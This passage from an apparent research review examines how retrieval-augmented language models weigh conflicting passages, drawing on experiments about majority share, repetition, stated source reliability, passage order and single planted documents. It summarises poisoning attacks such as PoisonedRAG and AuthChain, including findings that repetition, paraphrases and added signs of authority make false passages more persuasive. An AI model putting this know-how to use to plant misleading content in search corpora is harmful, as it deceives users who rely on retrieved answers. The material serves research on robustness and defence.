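| Llama2-70B | 4.0% | 27.1% | 41.6% | 37.1% | 78.4% | 97.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.9% | 12.3% | 48.3% | 24.3% | 50.5% | 95.4% |
| Proportional rule | 0% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| Majority rule | 0% | 0% | tie | tie | 100% | 100% |

The models responded to the balance of passages, but "herd" is a poor description of some of them, because they did not simply follow the majority. GPT-4 sided with the majority 91% of the time when the majority agreed with its prior answer, and half the time when the majority disagreed. This is roughly what would happen if its prior answer counted as an extra passage, which would turn a two-to-one majority against it into a tie. ChatGPT's result was close to the proportional rule with two opposing passages out of three, but well below it with one.

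The curve shows how far passages can move a model from its own answer, whether or not that answer was right. It doesn't measure how often the models adopted false claims, because Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly on its own. For some of these, the opposing passage gave the truth, so following the opposing majority was correct.

The columns for one passage in two and two in four have the same share but different numbers of passages. The log-odds rule predicts no difference between them, since n − m is zero in both. But on PopQA, seven of the eight models chose their prior answer more often with four passages. On StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions that require several steps of reasoning, the rate for ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed by about one percentage point or less. Language models wrote the original two passages, but the added ones included human-written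 text, such as Wikipedia extracts. The PopQA change could therefore come from the new kind of text rather than the number of passages.

### Nine web documents on a contested question

Retrieved results often contain several documents on each side of a question. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduced the GroupQA dataset to study such groups. It has 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which cover 95 subjects and include whether caffeine improves long-term memory and whether nuclear power counts as renewable.

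For each question, Naphade searched Google for both the affirmative claim and its denial. Two language models labelled the position of each document, and Naphade checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 99. The tested model saw the most relevant paragraph of each document, without its web address or date. The paragraphs split almost evenly, with an average of 4.54 for yes and 4.67 for no per question, because Naphade searched for both sides, so the split doesn't show how opinion on the web divides.

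Many GroupQA questions are open to dispute, and none of the documents is a planted falsehood, so a changed answer does not prove harm. The experiment shows which arrangements of evidence change a model's answer, and an attacker could use the same arrangements.

The table below shows the main results for four models. In the opposing tests, every document contradicted the answer the model gave without documents. The last two columns are averages over only the questions on which the model changed its answer.

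| Model | Agreed with document majority | Flips in general test | Flips with distinct opposing documents | Flips with opposing paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 68% | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
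| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Agreement of 68% to 73% with the majority doesn't by itself show that models follow it, because a model could reach that level without using the documents. Models learn from web text, so their prior answers may already match the side with more web pages. Random guessing between two answers would also match the majority half the time.

The flip rates help bound how much the documents raised agreement with the majority. If Llama's 12.1% flip rate comes from the same runs as its 69% agreement, the documents raised agreement by at most about 12 points, so Llama must have agreed with the majority on at least about 57% of questions before it read anything. Its average probability of "yes" also hardly changed, from 0.681 without documents to 0.688 with all of them, though changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. A direct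 test would be to remove documents from the larger side until it became the smaller one and check whether the answer changed too.

Asking a model what influenced it isn't a reliable way to find out. Naphade asked Llama which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each document in turn to see which one actually did. Llama's choice was correct on 26% of 200 questions. Prompting models to reason step by step shifted the average probability by less than half a percentage point. But the prompt came after they had given an initial answer, so this result is weak evidence about models that reason before they answer.

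### One argument in several wordings

The tests with opposing documents compare separate documents with paraphrases of a single one. Naphade used 200 questions and added up to ten opposing documents. A model that counts sources should change its answer more often when the documents are separate, and paraphrases after the first should make no difference.

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases than after reading distinct documents. Gemini changed its answer on 75.6% of questions with paraphrases and on 63.7% with distinct documents. Yet when it did change, it needed an average of 2.24 paraphrases and only 1.44 distinct documents. Both results can hold because distinct documents change the easy cases quickly and then have little further effect, while additional paraphrases keep changing answers that earlier ones didn't. These late changes raise both the share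 of answers changed and the average number of paraphrases needed.

With one or two documents, distinct documents changed more of Llama's answers than paraphrases did, but with more than two, paraphrases changed more. Naphade compares this with the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before.

Two differences between the paraphrases and the real documents may have affected these results. A program can write ten paraphrases of any document, but the average GroupQA question has fewer than five real documents on each side. Unless Naphade restricted the test to questions with enough real documents, the paraphrases had more chances to produce a change, which would raise both the flip rate and the number needed. GPT-4o's rewrites may also be clearer than the original web paragraphs. For example, one paragraph that GroupQA lists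 as evidence on diamond mining is a bibliography entry.

The first step of the curve is also hard to attribute to diversity, because a single document has no others to repeat or differ from. Any gap at that point between a paraphrase and a distinct document must come from the wording or the choice of document. For Llama, the final gap of seven percentage points is about 14 questions out of 200. The gap has the same direction in all four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't remove the problem with the number of documents.

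Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, provide some evidence that the paraphrases did not work by helping the models understand an argument they had missed. They asked models about invented events, so the models had no prior answer, and supplied one to five documents that all supported the correct answer. Adding exact copies or paraphrases did not significantly improve correctness. Adding documents from different genres, such as a news report and a blog post about the same event, improved it by 17% to 47%.

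Ross and colleagues also repeated the comparison on 252 questions for which no document contained the answer's exact or nearly exact wording. The advantage of different genres remained, so an easier match to the answer's words doesn't explain it. The models were small (1 to 12 billion parameters), and the documents did not contradict each other. In that setting, a paraphrase did not help a model find a fact, but paraphrases may matter more when a model has to choose between conflicting claims.

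GroupQA has a test closer to that situation. Naphade began with one document on each side and then added more. Models needed more evidence to change their answers than when all the documents opposed them, and they did so less often. For Llama, additional paraphrases lost their effect faster and distinct documents kept more of theirs. In the smaller models, paraphrases sometimes remained stronger. The advantage of repetition was therefore weaker and less consistent in the mixed contexts that matter most when true and false passages compete. (The order of the documents had a small effect too, with the first ones counting for more.)

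### Repeated text or additional sources?

In GroupQA, repetition and the number of apparent sources increase together, because each paraphrase looks like a separate document. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separated the two in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters.

The facts concerned 373 invented people, places, products and other entities, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Each test showed two tables about the same entity that differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. Schuster and colleagues asked for that value as a choice between A and B and recorded the probability the model assigned to each. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for position.

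They then attributed the tables to invented sources: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. They measured a model's preference for a source by the change in probability when the attribution was added. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second. All the models preferred a table with a named source to one without.

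In the main test, a government agency supported one value and social media users supported the other. Schuster and colleagues varied the number of users and how many times the users' table appeared. The last column shows the average change in source preference for each arrangement, compared with one table on each side.

| Support for the social media value | Named users | Copies of the table | Average change, in points |
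|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

Showing the table twice instead of once added 27.7 points when two users were named, while naming a second user added only 3.9 points when the table was shown twice. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the additional source.

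A careful reader would treat the first two arrangements alike, since the same two people support the claim in both. Whether two users should outweigh a government agency depends on how reliable each source is. If the agency is right 80% of the time and each user 60%, the odds favour the agency by 4 to 2.25, but if each user is right 70% of the time, the odds favour the users. In the last row, one user posts the same table twice. The second copy adds no evidence, however reliable the user is, yet all 13 models came to favour that user's value over the agency's.

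Source labels had some effect, because repetition influenced the models even more when neither table had a named source. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition also helped, but in most cases it did not restore their original preference for the agency.

When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to the basic two-table test, most models seldom chose it, although a reader would have no grounds for choosing between two contradictory, unattributed tables. OLMo-2 7B gave the option an average probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%. Tests that force a choice may therefore exaggerate how often some models would commit to the repeated claim.

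Their correction trains the model to give the same answer whether or not a table repeats. They made two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google. One, the teacher, stayed as it was. The other, the student, received additional training. The training goal, or loss, has two parts:

loss = 0.2 × (difference between teacher and student, both without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference between the teacher without repetition and the student with it)

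The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The first part keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student for changing its answer when one of the tables appears again. The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts about 12 entities, with newspapers and individuals as sources, and tested it on the other 361 entities, with governments and social media users as sources.

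This training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when one side had a government source and the other had none. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. When the sources were a government and social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The model's original preference for governments in that comparison was only 3.4 points, so the source label had much less influence than repeating a table.

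The correction transferred to new entities and sources, and the results are averages over seven training runs. However, Schuster and colleagues tested it on only one small model and on exact copies of tables, which they acknowledge software could remove before the model reads them. They didn't test it on paraphrases like Naphade's, which are harder to detect. Methods that count votes across passages also need to recognise copies, or an attacker can win the vote by repeating a false passage.

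### What models do with stated origins and reliability

Some models may count copies because the prompt doesn't make clear that they share a source. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) changed how a prompt divided evidence into records while keeping the content the same. Falsely splitting one body of evidence into more records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and falsely merging separate records reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. These results come from six publicly available models, and the whole study included 104,402 trials. Correct grouping could therefore reduce double counting, but false grouping would mislead the model just as easily.

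*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claim about where a message came from changes how much weight models give the message, even when nothing in the conversation verifies the claim. The models it tested were at least partly sensitive to whether sources depended on one another. An attacker can make five planted pages look independent by putting a different name on each.

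The other quantity in the log-odds rule is r, the reliability of a source. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested whether two reasoning models use r correctly when the prompt states it. Each model answered 200 four-option questions with a hint from an "independent predictor" of a given accuracy. A hint with 25% accuracy is no better than a random guess and should have no effect, and a hint with 0% accuracy is certainly wrong, but both models moved towards the suggested option in both cases. They also moved further at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%, although under the rule a higher accuracy should always move a reader further towards the hint.

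*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models on a similar task. Its prompts attributed a wrong option to a source that was supposedly correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. A Gemma model adopted the wrong option 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. The rates for a Claude model were 2.6% and 20.3%. A GPT model's rate rose only from 7.4% to 9.6%, and a Qwen model's stayed between 26% and 28%. Giving more weight to a source that is 90% reliable is reasonable, even when it is wrong on a particular question. Qwen's flat response is harder to defend, because the stated reliability made almost no difference.

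The test by Shao and colleagues comes closest to checking the whole log-odds rule, and it uses much newer models. Each of its 2,976 puzzles has a hidden value of 0 or 1 and two sources that each send three reports about it. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states which reports share a source and how strongly their errors depend on each other, so a program can calculate the exact probability a careful reader should give.

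The table shows how much weight four models gave to three agreeing reports from one source, expressed as the equivalent number of independent reports. The columns give the correlation between whether one of the source's reports is correct and whether another is. At a correlation of 1, the reports are either all correct or all wrong, as copies would be.

| Correlation between reports | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
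|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 | not listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 | not listed |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 | not listed |

Opus and Sol matched the exact weights almost perfectly. Haiku gave three copies nearly the weight of three independent reports, so copies did count as votes for this model. Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to the starting odds. The figures for Haiku and Luna are approximate, because no fixed set of weights described their answers well.

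Opus and Sol ran with reasoning switched on, while Haiku and Luna ran without it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of working through the calculation.

Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers became worse because they discarded two thirds of the evidence. Their root-mean-square error was about 21 percentage points from the correct probability. Haiku's answers also became worse when the reports were independent, but improved when they were copies. Luna rarely followed the instruction precisely, yet its answers improved even with independent reports, because it had been giving the evidence too little weight.

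These puzzles give the models error rates and correlations that a search engine doesn't provide for the pages it retrieves. A web page's text may also be persuasive in ways that a bare 0 or 1 is not. Opus and Sol's success shows that current models can discount dependent reports when the prompt describes the dependence. The models in Schuster and colleagues' test had a simpler clue, the same username above two identical tables, but still treated the repetition as additional support. Nobody has run that test on Opus or Sol, so it is unclear whether they would notice the copies without help.

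## Does the order of the passages matter?

In the log-odds rule, each passage adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the sum is the same in any order. If one of five passages gives 1899, the share of false passages is 20% whether that passage comes first or last, and a careful reader should be equally sure of 1889 either way. Language models don't always behave like this. Some give more weight to earlier passages (primacy), and some to later ones (recency). A model can also do both, so that the passages in the middle count least.

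Primacy may arise partly because most language models process text from left to right. Each word can draw only on the words before it, so the first passage influences how the model processes all the others. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) tested this idea by training two kinds of network to recall lists. The strictly left-to-right network recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and tended to begin recall with the first item. T5, which reads the whole list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin with any item. The paper links recency to training data in which a model mostly needs recent information.

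### Finding one true passage

The best-known result on order comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages for each of 2,655 search queries. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position in the list. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at the worst positions was below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

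The effect of position depended on the model. Llama 2 7B was more accurate only when the passage containing the answer was near the end of the prompt, while the 13B and 70B versions were more accurate when it was near the beginning or the end. The accuracy of Flan-UL2, which reads in both directions like T5, varied by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions, as long as the prompt was no longer than those the model had seen in training.

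Passage order still has a large effect on some newer models. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that accuracy was higher when the correct passage came early in the list and generally did not recover when it came at the end. Putting the correct passage first instead of last raised accuracy by 16 to 26 points in all six combinations of model and benchmark. With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of questions correctly when the correct passage was first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it was last.

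These experiments measure whether a model can find and use the correct passage, not which answer it chooses when passages disagree. The U-shaped curve suggests that a false passage would do less harm in the middle of the context, but a true passage would also be easier to override there. When the context contains both, moving one passage changes the position of at least one other, so the curve alone isn't enough to predict the result.

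### Choosing between two rival passages

Xie and colleagues tested order with one passage supporting the model's prior answer and one opposing it. The table shows how often four models chose the opposing answer, excluding "uncertain" replies. The last column shows the change in percentage points when the researchers added a second opposing passage, with all passages in random order.

| Model and question set | Opposing passage first | Opposing passage last | Effect of putting it first | Effect of a second opposing passage |
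|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 59.9% | 53.3% | +6.6 | +13.0 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 37.3% | 39.1% | −1.8 | +15.1 |
| PaLM 2, PopQA | 27.8% | 61.4% | −33.6 | +41.0 |
| Llama2-7B, PopQA | 17.2% | 66.7% | −49.5 | +23.8 |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 57.8% | 40.5% | +17.3 | +23.2 |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 29.5% | 26.4% | +3.1 | +26.8 |
| PaLM 2, StrategyQA | 23.1% | 56.4% | −33.3 | +2.4 |
| Llama2-7B, StrategyQA | 13.8% | 16.0% | −2.2 | +13.7 |

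ChatGPT showed a bias toward earlier passages and PaLM 2 showed a strong bias toward later ones, while order hardly affected GPT-4. Llama2-7B showed an extreme bias toward later passages on PopQA, as Liu and colleagues' results for the same model size would suggest. It showed almost none on StrategyQA, where it kept its prior answer about 85% of the time in either order. An order effect measured on one kind of question may therefore not apply to another, even for the same model.

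Adding a second opposing passage had a larger effect than changing the order in six of the eight rows. For GPT-4, the effect was more than eight times as large on both question sets. The exceptions were Llama2-7B on PopQA and PaLM 2 on StrategyQA, where moving one passage changed more answers than adding another. PaLM 2's 41-point change on PopQA may be a misprint, because the paper gives the same figure for two opposing passages out of three as for two out of two.

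Naphade ran a similar test on GroupQA's contested yes-or-no questions, with equal evidence on both sides. Llama-3.1-70B kept its prior answer 3.5% more often when the confirming evidence came first. The other models also favored the evidence that came first. The effect is much smaller than Llama2-7B's on PopQA and runs in the opposite direction. Naphade recommends putting retrieved documents in random order. Random ordering would stop one side from benefiting systematically, but the order could still decide an individual answer.

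### Planted passages and real search results

In tests, moving a single planted passage within a longer list has had small or inconsistent effects. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) placed one at the start, the end or a random position, and found no consistent or substantial difference in accuracy for either system it tested.

*GRADA* (2025) found that moving a PoisonedRAG text to the middle of the retrieved set lowered its average success rate by about 10%. One of the paper's comparisons suggests that the effect varies with the questions. The success rate stayed at 59% on HotpotQA, but fell from 56% to 54% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 37% on MS MARCO, another set of search queries. In that comparison, the text in the middle also lacked the copy of the question that PoisonedRAG texts normally begin with, so position may not explain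 the whole drop.

*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared controlled lists of passages with real search results. In the controlled test, Qwen 2.5 7B received five passages, one of which contained the answer. When the other four were unlikely to mislead the model, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the useful passage appeared.

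The researchers then replaced one of the four with a "hard distractor", a passage that doesn't contain the answer but has a more than 80% probability of leading the model to answer rather than refuse when it reads that passage alone. The hard distractor lowered accuracy by an average of 6.1 points in third place, where it was least distracting, and 7.4 points in fifth place, where it was most distracting. These averages cover the three positions of the useful passage that both tests included. Adding the distractor thus lowered accuracy about five times as much as moving it from third to fifth place. However, hard distractors don't necessarily state a false answer, and accuracy doesn't show how often the model adopted one.

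With real search results, order made little difference. Cuconasu and colleagues gave four models the top five results in ranked, reversed and random order, and in two orders based on the positions that had worked best in the controlled tests. Accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 68.5% to 71.7% for Qwen. None of the other orders differed significantly from random order, although one did in a further test with ten results. The researchers suggest that this is because useful and misleading passages both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top results to a favourable position promotes both. When the search step matched passages by meaning, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten.

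Order also had little effect on research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added up to three misleading documents to a list of search results, either at the front, at the back, or wherever the relevance ranking placed them. On average across six combinations of agent software and model, 66.2% of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents were at the front, 65.5% when they were placed by relevance and 64.5% when they were at the back. No combination varied by more than six percentage points between placements.

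In another test by Zhu and colleagues, adding one misleading document raised the adoption rate from 0 to 54.7%, and adding a second raised it by another 4.8 points. Both increases are larger than the 1.7-point difference between front and back placement. But an agent may summarise and rearrange documents before it writes its report, so a document at the back of the search results may not be at the back of the final prompt.

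### Separating position from share

In many attack experiments, the share of false passages and the position of the passages change together. Planted texts that closely match the question tend to rank first, so each additional one usually raises the share of false passages, pushes the true ones further down and removes the lowest-ranked result. It also adds a passage that addresses the question more directly than an ordinary search result does. Any of these changes could cause a rise in false answers.

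Models can also seem to favour the first documents for their position when they are favouring them for their relevance. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a model's answer. The first documents contributed most when the list was in ranked order, but contributions were about even across positions after shuffling. If the models had favoured the first positions regardless of content, those positions would still have contributed more. However, the prompts were fairly short and described the documents as ranked, which may have encouraged the models to rely on the first ones.

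Counterbalancing separates the effect of position from the effect of share by testing the false passages in every possible set of positions and averaging the results. There are k!/(m!(k − m)!) ways to place m false passages among k total passages, so with five passages, one false passage has 5 possible placements and two have 10.

Suppose a model picks one of five passages and repeats its answer. It picks the first passage 28% of the time, the second 24%, the third 20%, the fourth 16% and the fifth 12%. The table shows the model's adoption rate if every true passage states the correct answer.

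| Planted passages (of 5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the top | 28% | 52% | 72% | 88% |
| All at the bottom | 12% | 28% | 48% | 72% |
| Average over all placements | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

With one false passage, moving it from last place to first adds 16 points, almost as much as the 20 points that a second false passage adds on average. An experimenter who tested only the ranked order would conclude that the model is more easily misled than the proportional rule predicts. Averaging over all placements gives the right result because each position holds a false passage equally often, in 1 of the 5 placements with one false passage and in 4 of the 10 with two.

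Shuffling the list once and using that order for every question doesn't solve the problem. If the shuffle moves the top-ranked passage to fourth place, the planted passage will usually be fourth, and the measured rate will be close to 16% instead of 20%. A new random order for each question works on average, but with 100 questions, a given position could easily receive from 12 to 28 of the planted passages by chance. Assigning exactly 20 questions to each position avoids this imbalance without more runs. Testing every question in all five positions also keeps differences between questions from affecting the comparison, but it takes five times as many runs.

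When two of the five passages are false, they can be placed in ten ways. Moving an adjacent pair through the list, and wrapping from the end to the start, covers only five of these (positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 1). Each position then holds a false passage equally often, but the test omits the other five placements, such as 1 and 3, where at least one true passage sits between the false ones. A model might respond differently to two consecutive false passages, so the test needs all ten placements. The true passages should also be in random order within each placement, since some may be clearer than others.

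Averaging over counterbalanced passage orders doesn't always show how a model would answer if position had no effect. If the same position weights applied to a majority vote, two false passages would win only in the first two places, where they would have 52% of the weight. The average adoption rate would be 10%, compared with zero under an unweighted majority vote. Counterbalancing also can't remove the advantage of a planted passage that addresses the question more directly. Removing that advantage requires true and false passages of matched length and style, like those Lai and Huang wrote for FutureBench.

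Anyone who wants to predict a working system's errors should also test the passage order that the system uses. If the system passes results to the model in ranked order and a planted passage usually comes first, the relevant figure for the model in this example is 28%, not 20%.

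## Can one coherent false passage outweigh several correct ones?

Researchers who study poisoning often report that one planted document is enough to change a model's answer. This can describe three situations. A passage that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 may be the only text the model reads, or it may appear with four passages about paint and ticket queues, or with four that all give the correct year, 1889.

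When the planted passage appears alone or with passages about paint and tickets, it is the only one that gives a year. It makes up 100% of the answer-bearing passages, so even a model that always follows the majority would answer 1899. A false answer then shows that the passage was sufficient alone or alongside irrelevant passages, but not that it outweighed anything. It outweighs other passages only if the model answers 1899 when they give 1889. Against one, two, three or four such passages, the proportional rule predicts that the model will give the false answer 50%, 33%, 25% and 20% of the time. The majority rule predicts a tie against one and no false answers against two or more.

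### One planted passage and nothing else

One test in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* measures sufficiency directly by giving the model a single planted passage and no other text. The multiple-choice prompt had only one false option, so every wrong answer was the target answer, and adoption rates can be calculated from the published precision and recall. The table gives these rates for Natural Questions.

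| What the model read | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 3% | 3% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| One planted passage, ordinary prompt | 48% | 53% | 36% | 52% | 43% | 16% |
| One planted passage, prompt to trust it | 66% | 95% | 71% | 60% | 76% | 77% |

With the ordinary prompt, an unopposed false passage produced the false answer about half the time at most. The models already knew most of the true answers and could see them among the options, so the passage had to overcome that knowledge. GPT-4 gave the false answer to 53% of the questions under the ordinary prompt and to 95% when the prompt told it to be faithful to the context. A lone passage's high success rate may therefore depend as much on the model's instructions as on the passage.

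Dahal and Xiong tested whether a single planted passage is enough to produce the target answer. They took outputs that contained the target, removed passages from the prompt and ran the model again. On Natural Questions with five planted passages, 90 of 100 outputs contained the target only after the planting. When they removed all five, the target disappeared from 87 of those 90, so the planted text was the cause. When they kept one planted passage at a time, at least one was enough to produce the target in 91 of the 92 cases where it had appeared.

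The result of 91 out of 92 is evidence that one false passage can outweigh the true ones only if the true ones were still in the prompt. The paper doesn't say outright whether they were, but its other figures suggest they were not. When only one passage had been planted to begin with, keeping it together with the genuine passages would have repeated the original run, so the target answer should have returned every time. It returned in 57 of 60 cases on HotpotQA and 60 of 64 on Natural Questions, though some randomness in the model's output could also explain the missing cases. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, the target answer returned in 96 of 96 cases, but the planted passages had taken all five places, so there were no genuine passages to keep.

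The removal tests therefore measure whether one passage is enough for the attack to succeed. They are fairly generous, because a case counted as a success if any one of up to five passages worked, which gave the attack several chances, and the scorer used string matching.

A planted passage could also work in combination with a true one, with each providing one link in a chain of reasoning and only the planted link being false. Dahal and Xiong wrote 311 "split-knowledge" cases to test this, in which the planted passage was not supposed to be enough alone. They ran each case with both halves in the prompt, with each half missing in turn, and with both missing. A case counted as true composition only if the target answer appeared with both halves present and in none of the other three conditions.

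That almost never happened. With Llama-3-8B, the target appeared in 27 of the 311 outputs, up from 10 before the planting, and only 7 of the 27 met the strict test. With a different search model there were 2 strict cases, and with Llama-3.1-70B there were none. Part of the reason is that both halves have to reach the model, which happened in 149 of the 311 cases in the first set-up. But 17 of the 27 planted passages also produced the target by themselves, although they were designed not to, which suggests that the false passages that work are mostly self-contained.

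### Against passages that are only on topic

In the dilution test in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, adding ordinary search results to one planted passage barely changed F1 on any of the three question sets, probably because many of those results didn't state an answer. The paper's abstention rates support this explanation. When the best ordinary result for a HotpotQA question was the only context, GPT-4 answered "I don't know" 33% of the time and Claude 56%. The rates were 7% and 32% with no documents, and 2% and 18% with a guiding passage.

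The line could also be flat despite a real change in adoption. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 50 falsely, for an F1 of 50. If extra passages turn 30 of the false answers into "I don't know", the adoption rate drops from 50% to 20%, but F1 rises only to 59. If the same passages also make the model say "I don't know" to some questions it had been getting right, F1 might not change at all.

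Dahal and Xiong ran a comparable test on HotpotQA, giving Llama-3-8B ten search results instead of five. With one planted passage per question, the target appeared in 60 out of 100 outputs with five results and 59 with ten. With five planted passages, it appeared in 96 with five results and 78 with ten. This drop suggests that the number of planted passages isn't all that matters. It probably occurred because the planted passages had filled all five places, so the model received genuine passages only when it was given ten results. In the runs with one planted passage, four genuine passages were already present, and the five added ones ranked lower and were less likely to contain the answer.

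The highest success rates for a single planted document come from an attack called AuthChain, in *One Shot Dominance* (2025). Six models each answered 100 questions per question set using the top five search results, with one document planted in the corpus for each question. The attack's target answer appeared in 87% of outputs on HotpotQA, 82% on MS MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions, compared with 60%, 45% and 56% for a single text from the earlier PoisonedRAG attack. But the main test didn't count how many of the other four passages stated the correct answer, which may have ranged from none to all four. The rates therefore show that one planted document can succeed among ordinary search results, but not that it can outweigh several correct passages.

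Retrieving more documents is sometimes suggested as a defence because it might dilute the influence of a planted one. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MIRAGE* with 1,000 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical question set. For each question, they planted one false document in a corpus that also held the correct source document. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. A judge model counted the attack as successful only if the answer was wrong and reflected the planted document, a stricter standard than string matching.

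The published success rates cover only the questions for which the search step returned the planted document. Multiplying them by the retrieval rates gives whole numbers of questions, which lead to a rather different conclusion.

| Documents retrieved | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the planted document was among them | 757 | 859 | 951 |
| False answers | 593 | 585 | 597 |
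| Success rate where retrieved | 78% | 68% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall from 78% to 63% to dilution, although the number of false answers hardly changed. The longer list made the planted document less effective on average but also included it for another 194 questions. There may have been no dilution at all. On the additional questions, the document had matched too poorly to reach the top five. If it nearly always failed on these, the average would fall without any change on the original 757. PoisonedRAG texts showed the same pattern in this test, with 392, 389 and 401 false answers. Under either explanation, quadrupling the number of documents gave no net protection against false answers.

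### Against passages that state the correct answer

The best design for testing whether one passage outweighs several is the grid in *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which crosses zero to five planted passages with zero to five guiding ones. A language model wrote both kinds from the same instructions, with only the answer changed, so the true passages addressed the question as directly as the false ones. Ordinary search results rarely do. (The directness helps in the ranking too. With five guiding passages in the Natural Questions corpus, one of them came first for 69% of questions under Contriever, compared with 59% for planted ones in a separate run.)

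For all six models, F1 rose as guiding passages were added, which would not happen if one planted passage always prevailed. The gains were smaller when there were few planted passages, the case most relevant here, but scores with one planted passage had less room to improve, which could explain the difference. The paper plots the result for each combination of guiding and planted passages as a dot of varying size and colour, without giving figures, so it establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

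*One Shot Dominance* gives figures in a side experiment that deserves more attention than the paper's headline rates. The experiment used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents. The plain false documents were authentic documents with the correct answer changed to a wrong one, and a second version added signs of authority. Authentic documents with the correct answer made up 50%, 67% or 75% of the context. The paper gives only these proportions, but they would fit one, two or three authentic documents against a single false one. The table shows how often the target answer appeared in the output.

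| Share of false documents | 50% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4, plain | 41.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, signs of authority | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4, signs of authority | 55.4% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o, signs of authority | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |
| Proportional rule | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Majority rule | tie | 0% | 0% |

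All nine rates for plain false documents are below what the proportional rule predicts, and GPT-4o came close to following the majority. This is expected when the models' own knowledge also supports the correct answer. False documents with signs of authority exceeded the proportional rule in every column, although the models' knowledge contradicted them too. Raising the share of correct documents from 67% to 75% made little difference to their rate, which even rose slightly for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These documents may have prevailed on about two questions in five regardless of the number of correct passages, and failed on the rest.

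However, the scoring overstates the influence of the false documents because it again used string matching, which counts an answer containing the false claim even if it also gives the correct one. A model that reads three documents supporting one answer and a fourth citing an authority for another may reasonably mention both. If a judge confirmed the same proportion of string matches here as in Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test with one planted passage, GPT-4o's 46% would fall to between 27% and 34%, depending on how the uncertain cases are counted. This estimate is rough because the models and passages were different, but it would put the result close to the proportional rule and still far from the majority rule.

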